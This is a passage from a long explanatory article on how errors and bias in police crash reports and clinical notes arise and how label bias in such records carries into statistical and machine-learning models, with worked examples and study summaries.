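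Stiles and Miller excluded 224 pedestrian crashes from their main analysis because the Ohio dataset recorded alcohol without making clear whether the driver or the pedestrian had been drinking. An analyst who attributed the drinking to the pedestrian in every case, or to the driver in every case, would have no basis for it in the data. None of these findings gives an error rate for officers' judgements about alcohol, and any errors could run in different directions for drivers, who face prosecution, and pedestrians, who usually don't.

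### When only the driver can speak

Fault often depends on testimony, and a pedestrian who is killed or badly injured usually can't give any at the scene. If no one else saw the crash, the report may contain only the driver's version, as in the invented narrative about the pedestrian in dark clothing.

Streetsblog's *After a Fatal Crash, NYPD's Initial Version of Events Often Turns Out Wrong* describes the 2008 death of Rasha Shamoon, a New York cyclist. Police relied on accounts from the driver and his passengers to conclude that she had run a red light. Evidence at a civil trial showed that at least seven people had called 911 and that the driver had been speeding, and the jury found him 95% responsible. After a driver killed three-year-old Allison Liao in 2013, anonymous police sources told a newspaper that she had broken free from her grandmother. Video showed her holding her grandmother's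 hand in a marked crosswalk, with the signal in their favor. Streetsblog campaigns for safer streets and chose these cases because the first account was wrong, so they show that such errors happen but not how often. The error in the Liao case was in what police sources told a reporter, and the officer may have written something different on the crash report.

A project at the University of California, Berkeley, aims to measure the problem across California, where officers name the party "most at fault" in each crash. The researchers planned to test whether officers blamed the driver more often when there was a witness, using fatal and serious crashes from 2016 to 2023 between one motor vehicle and a pedestrian or cyclist. If so, they would estimate minimum correction factors for the state's fault statistics. In May 2026, TRB's research database listed the project, *Examining Attribution of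 Fault in Fatal & Serious Injury Crashes between Drivers*, as active, with no results and an expected completion date of November 30, 2026.

Officers could find drivers at fault more often in crashes with witnesses even if they judged every crash correctly. A downtown crossing at noon has more bystanders than a dark suburban highway, and drivers who hit people on marked crossings are more often at fault. The researchers planned to control for neighborhood and consider other explanations, but one neighborhood can contain both kinds of road. The result would also depend on who counts as a witness. Shamoon's case had witnesses from the start, but they were in the driver's car.

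### Fault in Columbus

Stiles and Miller examined 2,757 pedestrian crashes from 2015 to 2019 in Franklin County, Ohio, which includes most of Columbus. Officers found the driver at fault in 53.6%, the pedestrian in 36.4% and neither in 10.0%. In 445 crashes the driver was unknown, usually because they had left the scene, and officers never blamed the pedestrian. Excluding those crashes, officers blamed the pedestrian in about 43%.

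The 445 cases may not show that officers stopped blaming pedestrians because no driver was there to accuse them. Drivers who flee may have more to hide, and an officer may hold the flight itself against them.

Each step up the form's five-level injury scale, from no injury to death, was also associated with 35% higher odds that the officer blamed the pedestrian rather than the driver, after the researchers adjusted for the speed limit, the pedestrian's location and other factors. This may be because badly hurt pedestrians couldn't defend themselves. But it may also be because pedestrians who step out without warning are more likely to be at fault, and are hit harder because drivers have no time to brake. The severity codes also come from the same police data, so they include any errors officers made.

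Location mattered far more. Pedestrians in the middle of a block or in a travel lane had about 22 times the odds of being blamed as those at a marked intersection. The law may explain much of that difference. Ohio generally gives drivers the right of way outside crosswalks, and a Columbus ordinance forbids crossing elsewhere unless the crosswalks are "an unreasonable distance apart", a phrase it does not define.

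An officer can apply those rules correctly and still produce a misleading statistic. Downtown, signalised crossings on the main street that Stiles and Miller measured were 161 metres apart on average, and officers blamed the pedestrian in 17.5% of crashes on the district's major roads. In South Linden, a poorer and mostly Black neighborhood, the crossings on the main road were 429 metres apart and the figure was 55.5%. Stiles and Miller attribute the difference largely to the streets, but someone who saw only the fault column might conclude that people in South Linden walk more carelessly. They think that officers mostly had public safety in mind, and in their statistical model they found no effect of a neighborhood's income or racial makeup on whether officers blamed the pedestrian rather than the driver.

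The researchers were surprised that a driver's speeding had no detectable effect on who got the blame, and thought this might indicate a bias in favor of drivers. The finding is weak evidence either way, because officers recorded speeding in only 3.8% of the crashes. Where only the driver can say how fast the car was going, some speeding will go unrecorded.

### What would show bias

Some pedestrians and cyclists do cause crashes. Swedler, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *Injury and fatality risks for child pedestrians and cyclists on public roads*, found that 43% of injured American pedestrians under 10 were in "dart-out" crashes, compared with 19% of those aged 10 to 19 and 7% to 8% of adults in their twenties and thirties. The "dart-out" label comes from police reports, so drivers' accounts may have inflated these figures. But Swedler and colleagues also cite a simulator experiment in which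 six-year-olds would have been hit 8% of the time when crossing, while adults never would have been. That result doesn't depend on drivers' accounts, so at least part of the age difference is probably real.

For the same reason, the 36.4% in Columbus doesn't prove bias. Nobody knows the true share. A direct test would use crashes with good outside evidence, such as video or the speed and braking data that many cars store. Reviewers who hadn't seen the officer's finding would decide fault under the same traffic laws, and researchers would compare the two findings crash by crash. Comparing only the totals could hide errors that cancel out. If officers and reviewers each blamed the pedestrian in 36 of 100 crashes, but both did so in only 26 of the same crashes, officers would have wrongly blamed ten pedestrians and wrongly cleared ten others.

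The researchers could then group crashes by who could talk to the officer. If one-sided testimony is the cause, officers should wrongly blame pedestrians most often when only the driver could speak, and wrongly blame drivers most often when only the pedestrian could. A general prejudice against pedestrians would produce the first pattern without the second. The sample would need to include fast roads with few crossings, where cameras may be scarce, because Columbus officers blamed pedestrians most on those roads.

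## Medical notes checked against recordings, observers and patients

Unlike crashes, medical appointments are scheduled, so researchers can record or watch them and compare the clinician's note with what people said and did. Patients can also read their notes and object. These checks are better at showing that a note is wrong than that it is unfair, because a clinician can describe an appointment accurately in words that make the patient look dishonest or irresponsible.

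### Actors with hidden recorders

For *How accurate is the medical record?* (2020), Saul Weiner, Shiyuan Wang and colleagues sent actors posing as patients to see 36 doctors. The actors worked from four scripted cases and carried concealed audio recorders. When the researchers compared 105 notes with the recordings, they found 636 errors, and 90% of the notes had at least one. The doctors had left out 455 findings and recorded 181 findings that never occurred.

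The 90% figure includes omissions, and some are expected because a note without any would be close to a transcript. The 181 false entries, almost two per note, are harder to excuse.

In the United States, a doctor's payment for a visit has long depended on what the note documents. In 21 visits the note justified a higher charge than the recording did, and in 4 it justified a lower one. Careless mistakes should raise and lower the charge about equally often, so the imbalance suggests that payment rules shape what doctors write. It doesn't show that doctors lied, because software that fills in a complete normal examination at one click would also raise charges.

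### Normal findings that nobody checked

Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior*, identified which entries are most likely to be false. They had observers follow trainee emergency doctors in two hospitals, and told the doctors the study was about how they took histories and examined patients. Three of the twelve doctors withdrew when they learned its real purpose, leaving nine doctors and 180 patients.

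Emergency notes usually include a "review of systems", a list of symptoms the doctor asked about in each part of the body. Researchers who compared the notes with audio recordings confirmed 38.5% of the body systems listed there. Many doctors had written that all other systems were negative, which the researchers counted as a claim to have covered all fourteen. Without those blanket statements, the figure was 54.2%. For physical examinations, observers confirmed 53.2% of the body systems whose entries they could verify.

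Most of the unsupported entries had little to do with the patient's complaint. Among patients with abdominal, urinary or genital problems, 3 of 55 recorded examinations of that region were unsupported, compared with 27 of 33 recorded examinations of the ears, nose or throat. A doctor who reads the whole note can guess which findings to trust, but in a database "abdomen normal" and "ears normal" look equally reliable. Someone using the database to study ear disease would count many ears as normal that nobody had examined.

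Nine trainees from one program can't represent all doctors, and the observers, mostly undergraduates, may have missed quick examinations. But Berdahl and colleagues counted doubtful cases in the doctors' favor, and each doctor's accuracy was similar at both hospitals.

A recorded ear examination is weak evidence that the examination took place, but notes on counselling err mainly by omission. The systematic review *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?* (2009) includes a comparison with audio recordings in which notes had a sensitivity of 31% for advice on stopping smoking and 29% for advice on alcohol, with specificities of 99% and 100%. Doctors had left out most of the advice they gave but had almost never recorded advice they hadn't given, so a missing entry is weak evidence that no counselling took place.

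### Whose concerns reach the note

Michael Weiner, Mindy Flanagan and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, filmed 49 appointments at clinics for US military veterans and tracked who raised each topic. When the clinician raised a psychosocial issue, 92% of notes covered it, compared with 45% when the patient raised it. For biomedical issues, the figures were 49% and 31%. These percentages are rough because all four are shares of the full 49 notes, and it's unlikely that both sides raised both kinds of issue at every appointment.

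Reviewers judged 63% of notes accurate on issues that patients had raised, but only 43% accurate on issues that clinicians had raised. Patients were at a disadvantage in which issues were recorded, rather than in how accurately they were recorded. Selection therefore affects what is recorded from a single appointment, as well as which events are recorded at all.

The person who writes a note on a hospital ward often didn't make the decisions it records. Treloar, Ting and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in transcription*, filmed 135 bedside discussions in two Australian surgical units, where interns took notes while senior doctors talked. The interns correctly recorded 67.6% of the 1,230 points that reviewers had classed as important to the patient's care, omitted 28.3% and got 4.1% wrong. Individual interns ranged from 35.5% to 88.9% correct, and more experienced interns did no better. Apparent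 differences between patients in such notes may therefore partly reflect which intern wrote them.

One patient in the footage said "I still feel nauseous", but the intern wrote "Denies nausea or vomiting". An extraction system could perfectly preserve the note's attribution of this denial to the patient and still be wrong, because she had said something close to the opposite.

### Errors that patients find

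Bell, Delbanco and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care*, surveyed patients at three US health systems that let them read their notes online. Of 22,889 respondents who had read at least one note in the previous year, 21.1% said they had found a mistake, and 42.3% of those considered it serious. Wrong diagnoses and wrong medical histories were the most common mistakes that patients called very serious. In 23 cases, patients found another person's information in their notes.

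The 21.1% isn't an error rate for notes. Only 21.7% of the invited patients responded, and those who had found a mistake may have been more willing to respond. Nobody checked their reports. But patients probably miss many errors. Among people who had read four or more notes, 27% reported a mistake, compared with 10% of those who had read one. Health care workers reported mistakes more often than other patients did (31% against 19%), perhaps because they understood more of what they read.

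Patients also know things that a recording of the appointment wouldn't capture. One said she was blamed in a note for missing appointments that the clinic had cancelled, which appointment logs could confirm or refute. Another reported that DCIS, an early breast cancer that hasn't spread, had been recorded in a note as "disseminated cancer", and that a second doctor had offered condolences.

A record may contain errors even if no patient has corrected it. In a Swedish survey, *Errors, Omissions, and Offenses in the Health Record* (2023), half of 3,131 mental health patients said they had found an error in their records, a larger share than among other patients. About four in ten of the patients who had found an error or omission did nothing about it. Some of the American patients who did complain told Bell and colleagues that the mistake was still in their records.

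### How one error becomes three

Clinicians often write a hospital note by copying yesterday's and editing it, which saves time and keeps useful history in view. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste*, used software logs to trace the origin of every character in notes from an intensive care unit in Oregon. Between 2017 and 2022, the copied share of trainee doctors' notes rose from 42% to 56%, and the share they typed or dictated fell from 18% to 9%, with the rest coming from templates.

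A reviewer then compared the copied text in 173 notes from 2022 with orders, test reports and medication records, and found at least one error in 86% of the notes. Most of the errors were omissions. One note contained "No new imaging," copied from two days earlier, although the patient had since had two X-rays. The reviewer checked only copied text, so the study doesn't show that typed text is more accurate. Notes with a larger share of copied text had more outdated statements but not more errors of other kinds.

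Nearly half of the 173 notes contained text by another author, so matching entries may be copies of a single entry, as in Garfinkel's clinic files. Suppose doctors get a patient's drug allergy wrong 1 time in 20. If three doctors each ask the patient, and their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 1 in 8,000. If the second and third doctors copy the first, the chance is still 1 in 20. If the first doctor is wrong, a program that resolves conflicts by majority vote would choose the copied error over the correct entry of a fourth doctor who had asked the patient.

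The hospital's logs can show which of the two situations occurred, but a model given only the text of the notes doesn't have those logs. Identical wording is a clue that one note came from another, and an AI summary that paraphrases each note would remove that clue.

### Doubt, blame and disparagement

Copying also carries forward a clinician's opinion of the patient. Stigmatizing language is wording that casts doubt on, blames or disparages the patient. These examples are invented:

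| Kind | Wording that may stigmatize | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt | "Insists the pain is 9 out of 10" | "Reports pain of 9 out of 10" |
| Blame | "Noncompliant with insulin" | "Has missed insulin doses because she can't afford them" |
| Disparagement | "Drug-seeking" | "Asked for a higher dose of oxycodone" |

Only the first pair differs purely in wording. The second alternative includes a fact that the clinician would have had to ask about, and the third replaces a judgement about motive with something the patient did. Examples in the research have the same problem. *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* (Xavier, Carrington and Lambert, 2026) contrasts a patient who "refused to cooperate again" despite reminders with one who "declined the procedure" after a discussion of its risks, but those two patients may have behaved differently.

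Counts can show which patients clinicians use such wording about, but finding out whether it changes later care takes experiments. Himmelstein, Bates and Zhou (2022), in *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record*, searched 48,651 admission notes from one US academic hospital for words that guidelines on diabetes, addiction and pain advise against. They flagged 2.5% of the notes. After adjustment for patients' age, sex and language and for who wrote the note, notes about Black patients were 0.67 percentage points more likely to be flagged than notes about white patients (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 1.18). The gap was about two points among patients with diabetes or a substance use disorder, and one point among those with chronic pain.

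The 2.5% figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's own counts. It reports 5,768 uses of "abuse" and 1,293 of "refused", but only 1,197 flagged notes. Repetition within notes could explain some of the difference, but hardly all of it, so the overall figure is less reliable than the direction of the gap.

Two other American studies found negative descriptions more often in Black patients' notes. In Chicago, *Negative Patient Descriptors* (Sun et al., 2022) examined the notes of 18,459 patients and found at least one negative description for 11.3% of Black patients and 3.9% of white patients. Those shares give an odds ratio of about 3.1, before adjusting for differences in health or circumstances. In maternity care, *A Natural Language Processing Approach to Identify Negative Patient Descriptors* (2025) reports higher odds of such descriptions for Black patients in five types of note, and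 for patients who had public insurance or paid for themselves.

In the largest study, *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility*, Beach and colleagues (2025) analysed 13,065,081 notes about 1.5 million patients in a mid-Atlantic health system. They found terms that undermined the patient's credibility in 0.82% of notes, and terms that supported it in even fewer. Counting both helps guard against mistaking a difference in note length for bias, because if clinicians merely wrote longer notes about one group, both kinds of term should be more common in that group's notes.

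### Why estimates run from under 1% to over half

Much of the variation in how often studies find stigmatizing language comes from how they define it. Sethi, Caskey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models*, looked only for language about addiction and found it in 0.72% of intensive care notes from Wisconsin. Zolezzi, Elamin and colleagues (2026), in *Words Matter*, studied mental health notes in Qatar using a far broader definition, which included "a schizophrenic patient" in place of "a patient with schizophrenia". They found such language in 62.7% of notes, but only 18.3% contained disapproval or questioned the patient's credibility.

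The measured rate of stigmatizing language also depends on the setting and on whether notes or patients are counted. *Identifying Patterns of Stigmatizing Language Use in the Safety Net* (2026) reports stigmatizing terms in 1.0% of inpatient notes and 0.1% of outpatient notes in a US health system that serves many poor patients. Overall, 0.6% of notes but 3.1% of patients were flagged, because most patients have several notes and one flagged note is enough to count the patient.

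| Study | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| *Identifying Patterns of Stigmatizing Language Use in the Safety Net* | 15.0 million notes of all kinds | 0.6% |
| Sethi and colleagues | 288,130 intensive care notes, addiction language only | 0.72% |
| Beach and colleagues | 13.1 million notes, language undermining credibility | 0.82% |
| Himmelstein and colleagues | 48,651 admission notes | 2.5% |
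| Sun and colleagues | 18,459 patients, not notes | 8% to 9% |
| Zolezzi and colleagues | 300 mental health notes, broad definition | 62.7% |

Word lists also catch innocent uses. A search for "junky" finds descriptions of coughs as well as insults, and a search for "controlled" finds well-managed diabetes. Chen, Alfred and Cohen (2025), in *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning*, used 5,043 sentences from a Boston hospital that earlier researchers had selected for containing suspect words. Annotators who read the sentences in context judged 35.6% of them not stigmatizing.

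Chen and colleagues compare the remaining 64.4% with another large study's estimates of 43% to 59% for several types of note, and attribute the difference to their longer word list. A simpler explanation is that every sentence in their sample already contained a suspect word, so the 64.4% isn't a prevalence. The annotators judged 71.5% of the selected sentences about Black patients stigmatizing, against 63.7% of those about white patients. If they were right, counting suspect words alone would understate the gap between the two groups.

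### From wording to bias

A doubtful tone in a medical note may be justified. If a patient says he takes his tablets every day but the pharmacy has dispensed none for months, a clinician who writes only "takes tablets daily" would mislead the next doctor. Himmelstein and colleagues acknowledge that accurate notes may sometimes need words such as "nonadherence". One of their examples of stigmatizing language is "Questionable if hyperalgesia or drug seeking behavior". The phrase is unflattering, but it allows for another explanation, hyperalgesia (an abnormally strong sensitivity to pain). An extraction system with a yes-or-no field for drug seeking could lose both the doubt and the alternative explanation.

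In ordinary speech "denies" suggests guilt, but clinicians routinely use it to mean that a patient said no when asked about a symptom. One patient in the survey by Bell and colleagues objected to a cardiologist who kept writing that she "denied" symptoms he had never asked about, an error that politer wording such as "reports no shortness of breath" would not have corrected.

Differences between groups are stronger evidence than single words, but they have several possible causes. Clinicians may doubt Black patients more than white patients who say the same things. Patients with less money may also miss more doses and appointments, which clinicians then record in blaming language. Himmelstein and colleagues had no data on income, but they found no racial pattern in the neutral alternatives to their listed words, which counts against the idea that notes about Black patients just discuss these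 subjects more. The racial pattern in the listed words also didn't come from a few clinicians.

Race may affect how clinicians describe patients partly through the conditions they associate with it. *Negative Descriptors of Patients With Sickle Cell Disease* (Wesevich, Vangelatos and colleagues, 2026) found that Chicago patients with the disease had 2.46 times the adjusted odds of a negative description compared with other Black patients. Doctors often treat this painful blood disease with opioids. The patients' odds were similar to those of patients with opioid use disorder who didn't have sickle cell disease, so suspicion of opioid use may explain much of the difference.

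A word search can't find bias expressed in neutral words, or the concerns that veterans raised and their clinicians left out. Haldar, Bear Don't Walk and Akter (2025), in *From Context to Care*, give the example of a note in which a patient mentions using tobacco in cultural ceremonies and the clinician warns her about smoking. The wording is neutral, but the note arguably treats her culture as a health risk. They suggest that judging such cases may require audio, video or the patient's own account, and point out that members of the same community can disagree about which wording is respectful.

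A recording would show whether the patient "insisted" or just answered a question, and whether she gave a reason for missing her insulin, but not whether the reason was true. Actors can solve that problem because the script determines the facts. Researchers could send Black and white actors to the same doctors with the same story and compare the notes. If doctors wrote "claims" more often about the Black actors, differences in income, illness or past behaviour could not explain it. Researchers would need several actors of each race, since one actor may be more convincing than another.

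## How errors in records become errors in models

If clinicians doubt one group of patients more than another, a model trained on their notes will learn to reproduce that bias. The model may still look accurate, because developers usually test it on more notes by the same clinicians. The notes then serve as ground truth, the answers that developers treat as correct when they train or score a model.

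An event, the record of it and a model's output are separate things. In a crash, the event is what the driver and the pedestrian did, the record is who the officer blamed, and the output is who the model identifies as at fault. Developers can easily compare the output with the record, but seldom with the event.

Label bias is error in the recorded outcome that differs between groups or situations. A model that fits the record well learns this error. This does more damage than if officers made the same kinds of mistake about everyone, which would mostly make the model's predictions less precise.

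### Two groups with the same share of fault

Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B each have one crash, and 20% of each group are at fault. Officers blame 90% of the people at fault in each group. They also blame 5% of the faultless people in group A and 20% of those in group B, perhaps because people in group B are more often too badly hurt to give their side.

| | Group A | Group B |
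|---|---|---|
| Truly at fault | 200 | 200 |
| At fault, and the officer blames them | 180 | 180 |
| Faultless, but the officer blames them | 40 | 160 |
| Total at fault according to the records | 220 (22%) | 340 (34%) |
| Records that match the truth | 940 (94%) | 820 (82%) |

A perfect extractor would agree with the records 100% of the time, but with the truth only 94% of the time in group A and 82% in group B. This 12-point gap comes entirely from false blame in the records. A model that identified true fault in every crash would agree with group B's records only 82% of the time, so a developer who scored both against the records would choose the extractor.

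Suppose an insurer trains a model on these records to predict who will be at fault in a crash, and flags anyone whose predicted risk is above 30%. If the model knows only which group a person belongs to, its best prediction is the group's recorded share, so it flags everyone in group B and nobody in group A, even though the true risk is the same in both. Adding a million more records of the same kind would only reduce the statistical uncertainty around the 34% estimate for group B.

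Real models use more inputs, such as speed and location, and would seldom flag an entire group. The records also contain real information, since 53% of the people officers blamed in group B were at fault, compared with 3% of those they didn't blame. A model can learn something true from these records and still overstate group B's risk.

### Recovering the true share

If researchers know how often the records are wrong, they can work backwards from the recorded share to the true one. They need the records' sensitivity, which is 90% in both groups, and their specificity, which is 95% in group A and 80% in group B. The recorded share is the sum of the people whom officers rightly blame and those whom they wrongly blame:

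recorded share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

true share = (recorded share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For group A, this is (0.22 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.17 ÷ 0.85 = 20%. For group B, it is (0.34 + 0.80 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.14 ÷ 0.70 = 20%.

Rogan and Gladen devised the correction for medical screening. Their paper, *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease. Researchers have since applied the correction to crash narratives in Texas.

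Using the formula requires the records' own error rates, which only an outside source can supply, as the New York judges did for part of the police's stop files. The extractor's error rates can't replace them. When developers score a perfect extractor against the records, its sensitivity and specificity are both 100%, and with those values the formula leaves group B's figure at 34%.

Correcting both groups with the same average error rate can be worse than making no correction. In the example, officers wrongly blame 12.5% of all faultless people. If an analyst uses that figure for everyone, the formula gives 12.3% for group A and 27.7% for group B, which widens the gap from 12 points to more than 15.

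Even the right kind of audit may be too small to give a precise correction. Exact values for sensitivity and specificity are very hard to obtain, according to the documentation for a Bristol Vaccine Centre software package. Suppose auditors check 50 faultless people in group B and find that officers blamed 10 of them. The 95% confidence interval for the rate of false blame runs from about 11% to 33%, and the corrected share of fault could then be anywhere from 2% to 29%. The formula can also give impossible answers. If the recorded share were 15% and the rate of false blame 20%, the corrected share would be below zero, a sign that at least one input was wrong.

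The correction also applies only to totals. It shows that officers wrongly blamed about 160 of the 340 people in group B, but not which ones, so it can't clear anyone's name.

### Bills as a measure of illness

An accurate record can still cause errors in a model if it measures something other than what the model's users want to know. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The health systems wanted to find people with complex medical needs, but the developers had trained the program to predict medical costs. The bills were genuine, but Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers attribute this gap to barriers to care, such as transport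 and work, and to problems in how doctors and Black patients interact.

The researchers obtained the scores and medical data of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The program looked fair as a predictor of costs: among patients with scores in the top 5%, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile, where patients qualified automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. The program did not use race as an input, so a developer could not have fixed this disparity by removing race.

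In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff. This raised the Black share of the selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. A better guide to what a developer could achieve is their second experiment, in which they trained new models on different labels:

| What the model learned to predict | Black share of the highest-risk group | Share of all costs in that group | Share of all active chronic conditions in that group |
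|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs, from emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The choice involves a trade-off, since the model that was best at finding illness was worst at finding expensive patients, and the extra-care programs exist partly to save money. Doctors made the final decision about most patients but corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those they enrolled, compared with 18.3% under random selection among patients with similar scores.

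The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. When Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the company to replace cost with an index of cost and health, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients compared with white patients who had the same scores fell by 84%. They could do this because the data included diagnoses and laboratory results as well as bills. But patients who seldom see a doctor have fewer chances to be diagnosed, so the recorded conditions may still understate illness among Black patients.

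### Asking the patient instead

Emma Pierson and her colleagues changed whose judgement served as the label. Radiologists grade knee arthritis from X-rays on a standard scale, and Black patients report more pain than other patients with the same grade. According to Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, this had led some people to wonder whether something outside the knee, such as stress, was making the pain worse.

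In 2021, Pierson's team trained a model to predict from the X-ray how much pain the patient reported, instead of which grade a radiologist would give. Among 1,295 patients kept out of the training data, the radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain, and the model's predictions for 43%. The X-rays therefore contained information about pain that the grades left out, and a model trained to copy the grades would probably have left it out too. The new model also did worse when the researchers removed Black, poorer or less educated patients from its training data, even though they kept the amount of data the same.

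More than half of the gap remained unexplained, and patients' reports of pain can also be biased. But patients are the best available source on their own pain because nobody else can feel it. A driver's account of who caused a crash has no such advantage over a pedestrian's.

### When extra information makes predictions worse

Developers often give a model all the data they have, expecting useful facts to improve its predictions and useless ones to do no harm. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that this can fail under label bias. The paper's main example is a model that judges might use to estimate whether an arrested person will commit another crime. Its developers can't observe crimes directly, so they train it to predict arrests.

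Suppose two men have two arrests each. The first lives in a neighborhood where police make an arrest for one offense in five, and the second lives where they make one for every ten. Two arrests suggest about 10 offenses by the first man and 20 by the second. If neighborhood itself has little effect on behavior, the second man is more likely to offend again. But past behavior predicts future behavior imperfectly, while the difference in policing continues, so the first man may be more likely to be arrested again next year. In that case, a model given both men's neighborhoods would predict arrests more accurately and crimes less accurately than one given only their past arrests.

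Developers should leave a piece of information out of a model if, among people who are alike on everything else in the model, it goes with a higher recorded outcome but a lower true one, or the reverse. In the common case of a linear model, they should also leave it out if it has no relation to the true outcome among those people. Group membership in the crash example meets this second condition, because it predicts blame but not fault. Without it, the insurer's model would predict 28% for everyone and flag nobody. A prediction of 28% is still too high, but the average squared error against the true 20% falls from 100 to 64 squared percentage points.

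The rule depends on knowing how the information relates to the truth, which the records can't show. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the rule on 25,918 felony cases from a large US county. The arrests and rearrests were real, but the researchers had to simulate the new crimes. Including whether an arrest took place in a heavily policed district made the predictions worse under some of their assumptions about crime and better under others. The test therefore shows when the information would do harm, but not whether it does in that county.

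Their second test used a synthetic version of Obermeyer's data, which included a direct measure of illness. One model used 128 facts about patients' current health, and another used 150 facts by adding past costs and demographics. For every program size they tried, the smaller model found more of the people who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year. It also selected more Black patients. The usual advice to include more information still generally holds when recorded and true outcomes differ only by random, independent noise.

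### People who never enter the file

In the crash example, everyone has a record and only some entries are wrong. A model can also produce errors when every entry is right, if some people are more likely to have a record than others.

Suppose officers see 100 white people and 100 Black people commit assault, and 400 people of each race jaywalk. They stop everyone who commits assault, half of the Black jaywalkers and none of the white ones. Once they stop someone, they treat both races alike, using force in 20% of assault stops and 5% of jaywalking stops. Accurate records would show force in 20 of 100 stops of white people (20%) and in 30 of 300 stops of Black people (10%). The police would seem gentler with Black people, even though they used force on 10 Black jaywalkers and no white ones.

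Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, argue that this problem affects many studies of police discrimination. An analyst could solve it in the invented case by comparing assaults only with assaults. But in real records, the white people whom officers stopped may have behaved more threateningly in ways nobody wrote down, in which case no set of control variables is sure to make the groups comparable.

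Knox and colleagues reanalysed New York City data from 2003 to 2013. An analysis that assumed no racial bias in stops implied that police had handcuffed 10,000 Black and Hispanic people because of their race, but they put the number at about 56,000. The estimated share of force against Black and Hispanic people that was discriminatory rose from 10% to 39%. Their figures depend on how many stops were discriminatory, which the stop records don't show. They took that number from earlier studies, and they acknowledge that some of their remaining assumptions are hard to verify.

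### Can an analyst ignore the missing people?

In *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020) replied that biased selection need not ruin every study. Their example is a prosecutor who reads an officer's incident report and decides whether to charge the person arrested. Even if the officer discriminated in making the arrest, researchers can ask whether the prosecutor would have decided differently if the same report had listed a different race for that person.

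To estimate from existing records how a suspect's perceived race affects charging decisions, researchers need a condition called subset ignorability. Among arrested people with the same recorded facts, the race the prosecutor perceives must be unrelated to the decision the prosecutor would make if they perceived a given race. In symbols, this is Y(z) ⊥ Z | X, M = 1, where Z is the perceived race, Y(z) is the charging decision if the perceived race were z, X is the facts the researchers have, and M = 1 means that police made an arrest. The condition fails if, for example, prosecutors rely on witness statements that the researchers don't have, and white suspects' files contain such statements more often.

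Knox and colleagues responded in August 2020 with *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated*. They argue that the condition holds for police stops only if separate biases cancel out exactly. If officers stop Black people for jaywalking and white people only for assault, the two sets of stops are comparable only if officers are equally violent towards jaywalkers and people who commit assault. They would rather report the range of answers consistent with the data than assume that the biases cancel out.

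Critics of the condition have the better case on force during stops, because the officer who decides to use force saw the whole encounter, while an analyst has only what the officer chose to write. The condition is more believable for a prosecutor who works entirely from written files, if the researchers have all of those files. Gaebler and colleagues say that their framework can also cover a single decision-maker, but that requires the officer's impression of race when making the stop to be separable from the impression when deciding to use force.

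Even in the prosecutor's case, the method takes the incident report as given. Suppose an officer writes "resisted" about Black suspects and "pulled away" about white suspects who did the same thing. A prosecutor who treats identical reports identically would pass the test and still charge more of the Black suspects. A model trained on those charging decisions could do the same, reproducing the officer's bias.

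### Learning from the officers who arrest the most

After studying Florida's speeding tickets, Goncalves and Mello worked with Emily Weisburst to find a way to estimate who was missing from arrest records. Their method relies on some officers making far more arrests than others on the same kind of shift. The officers who make the most arrests probably pass over the fewest people, so their arrests should come closest to showing everyone whom at least one officer would have arrested.

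In *Selection Bias and Racial Disparities in Police Use of Force*, Goncalves, Mello and Weisburst (2025) studied arrests and police use of force in Chicago and Seattle. Black people made up 56% of those arrested but about 49% of potential arrestees. Police used force in 2.85% of arrests of Black people and 2.3% of arrests of other people.

Those rates leave out everyone police could have arrested but didn't. The shares of 56% and 49% imply that other potential arrestees were about three-quarters as likely as Black ones to end up in the arrest data. Multiplying the 2.3% by three-quarters makes the groups comparable and gives about 1.7%. The gap is then 1.1 points, twice the gap in the arrest records. About 70% of it remained after the researchers accounted for age, gender and type of offence.

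The method assumes that officers on the same assignment come across the same potential arrestees, and that the most active officer would arrest anyone a colleague would. The second assumption would fail if, for example, the busiest officers concentrated on drug arrests and ignored drunken fights. Together, the assumptions imply limits on the racial mix of each officer's arrests. The data didn't violate those limits, which supports the assumptions but doesn't prove them. The estimate also takes patrol assignments as given, so it misses any bias in where commanders send officers.

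Goncalves and colleagues also checked how their correction would change the results of a well-known study by the economist Roland Fryer, which had found no bias against Black people in police shootings and, if anything, a gap in the other direction. If selection there resembled selection in Chicago and Seattle, the correction would shrink that gap but not reverse it. Biased selection can hide discrimination, but knowing that a dataset has this problem isn't enough to tell how much discrimination is hidden.

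### Feedback loops

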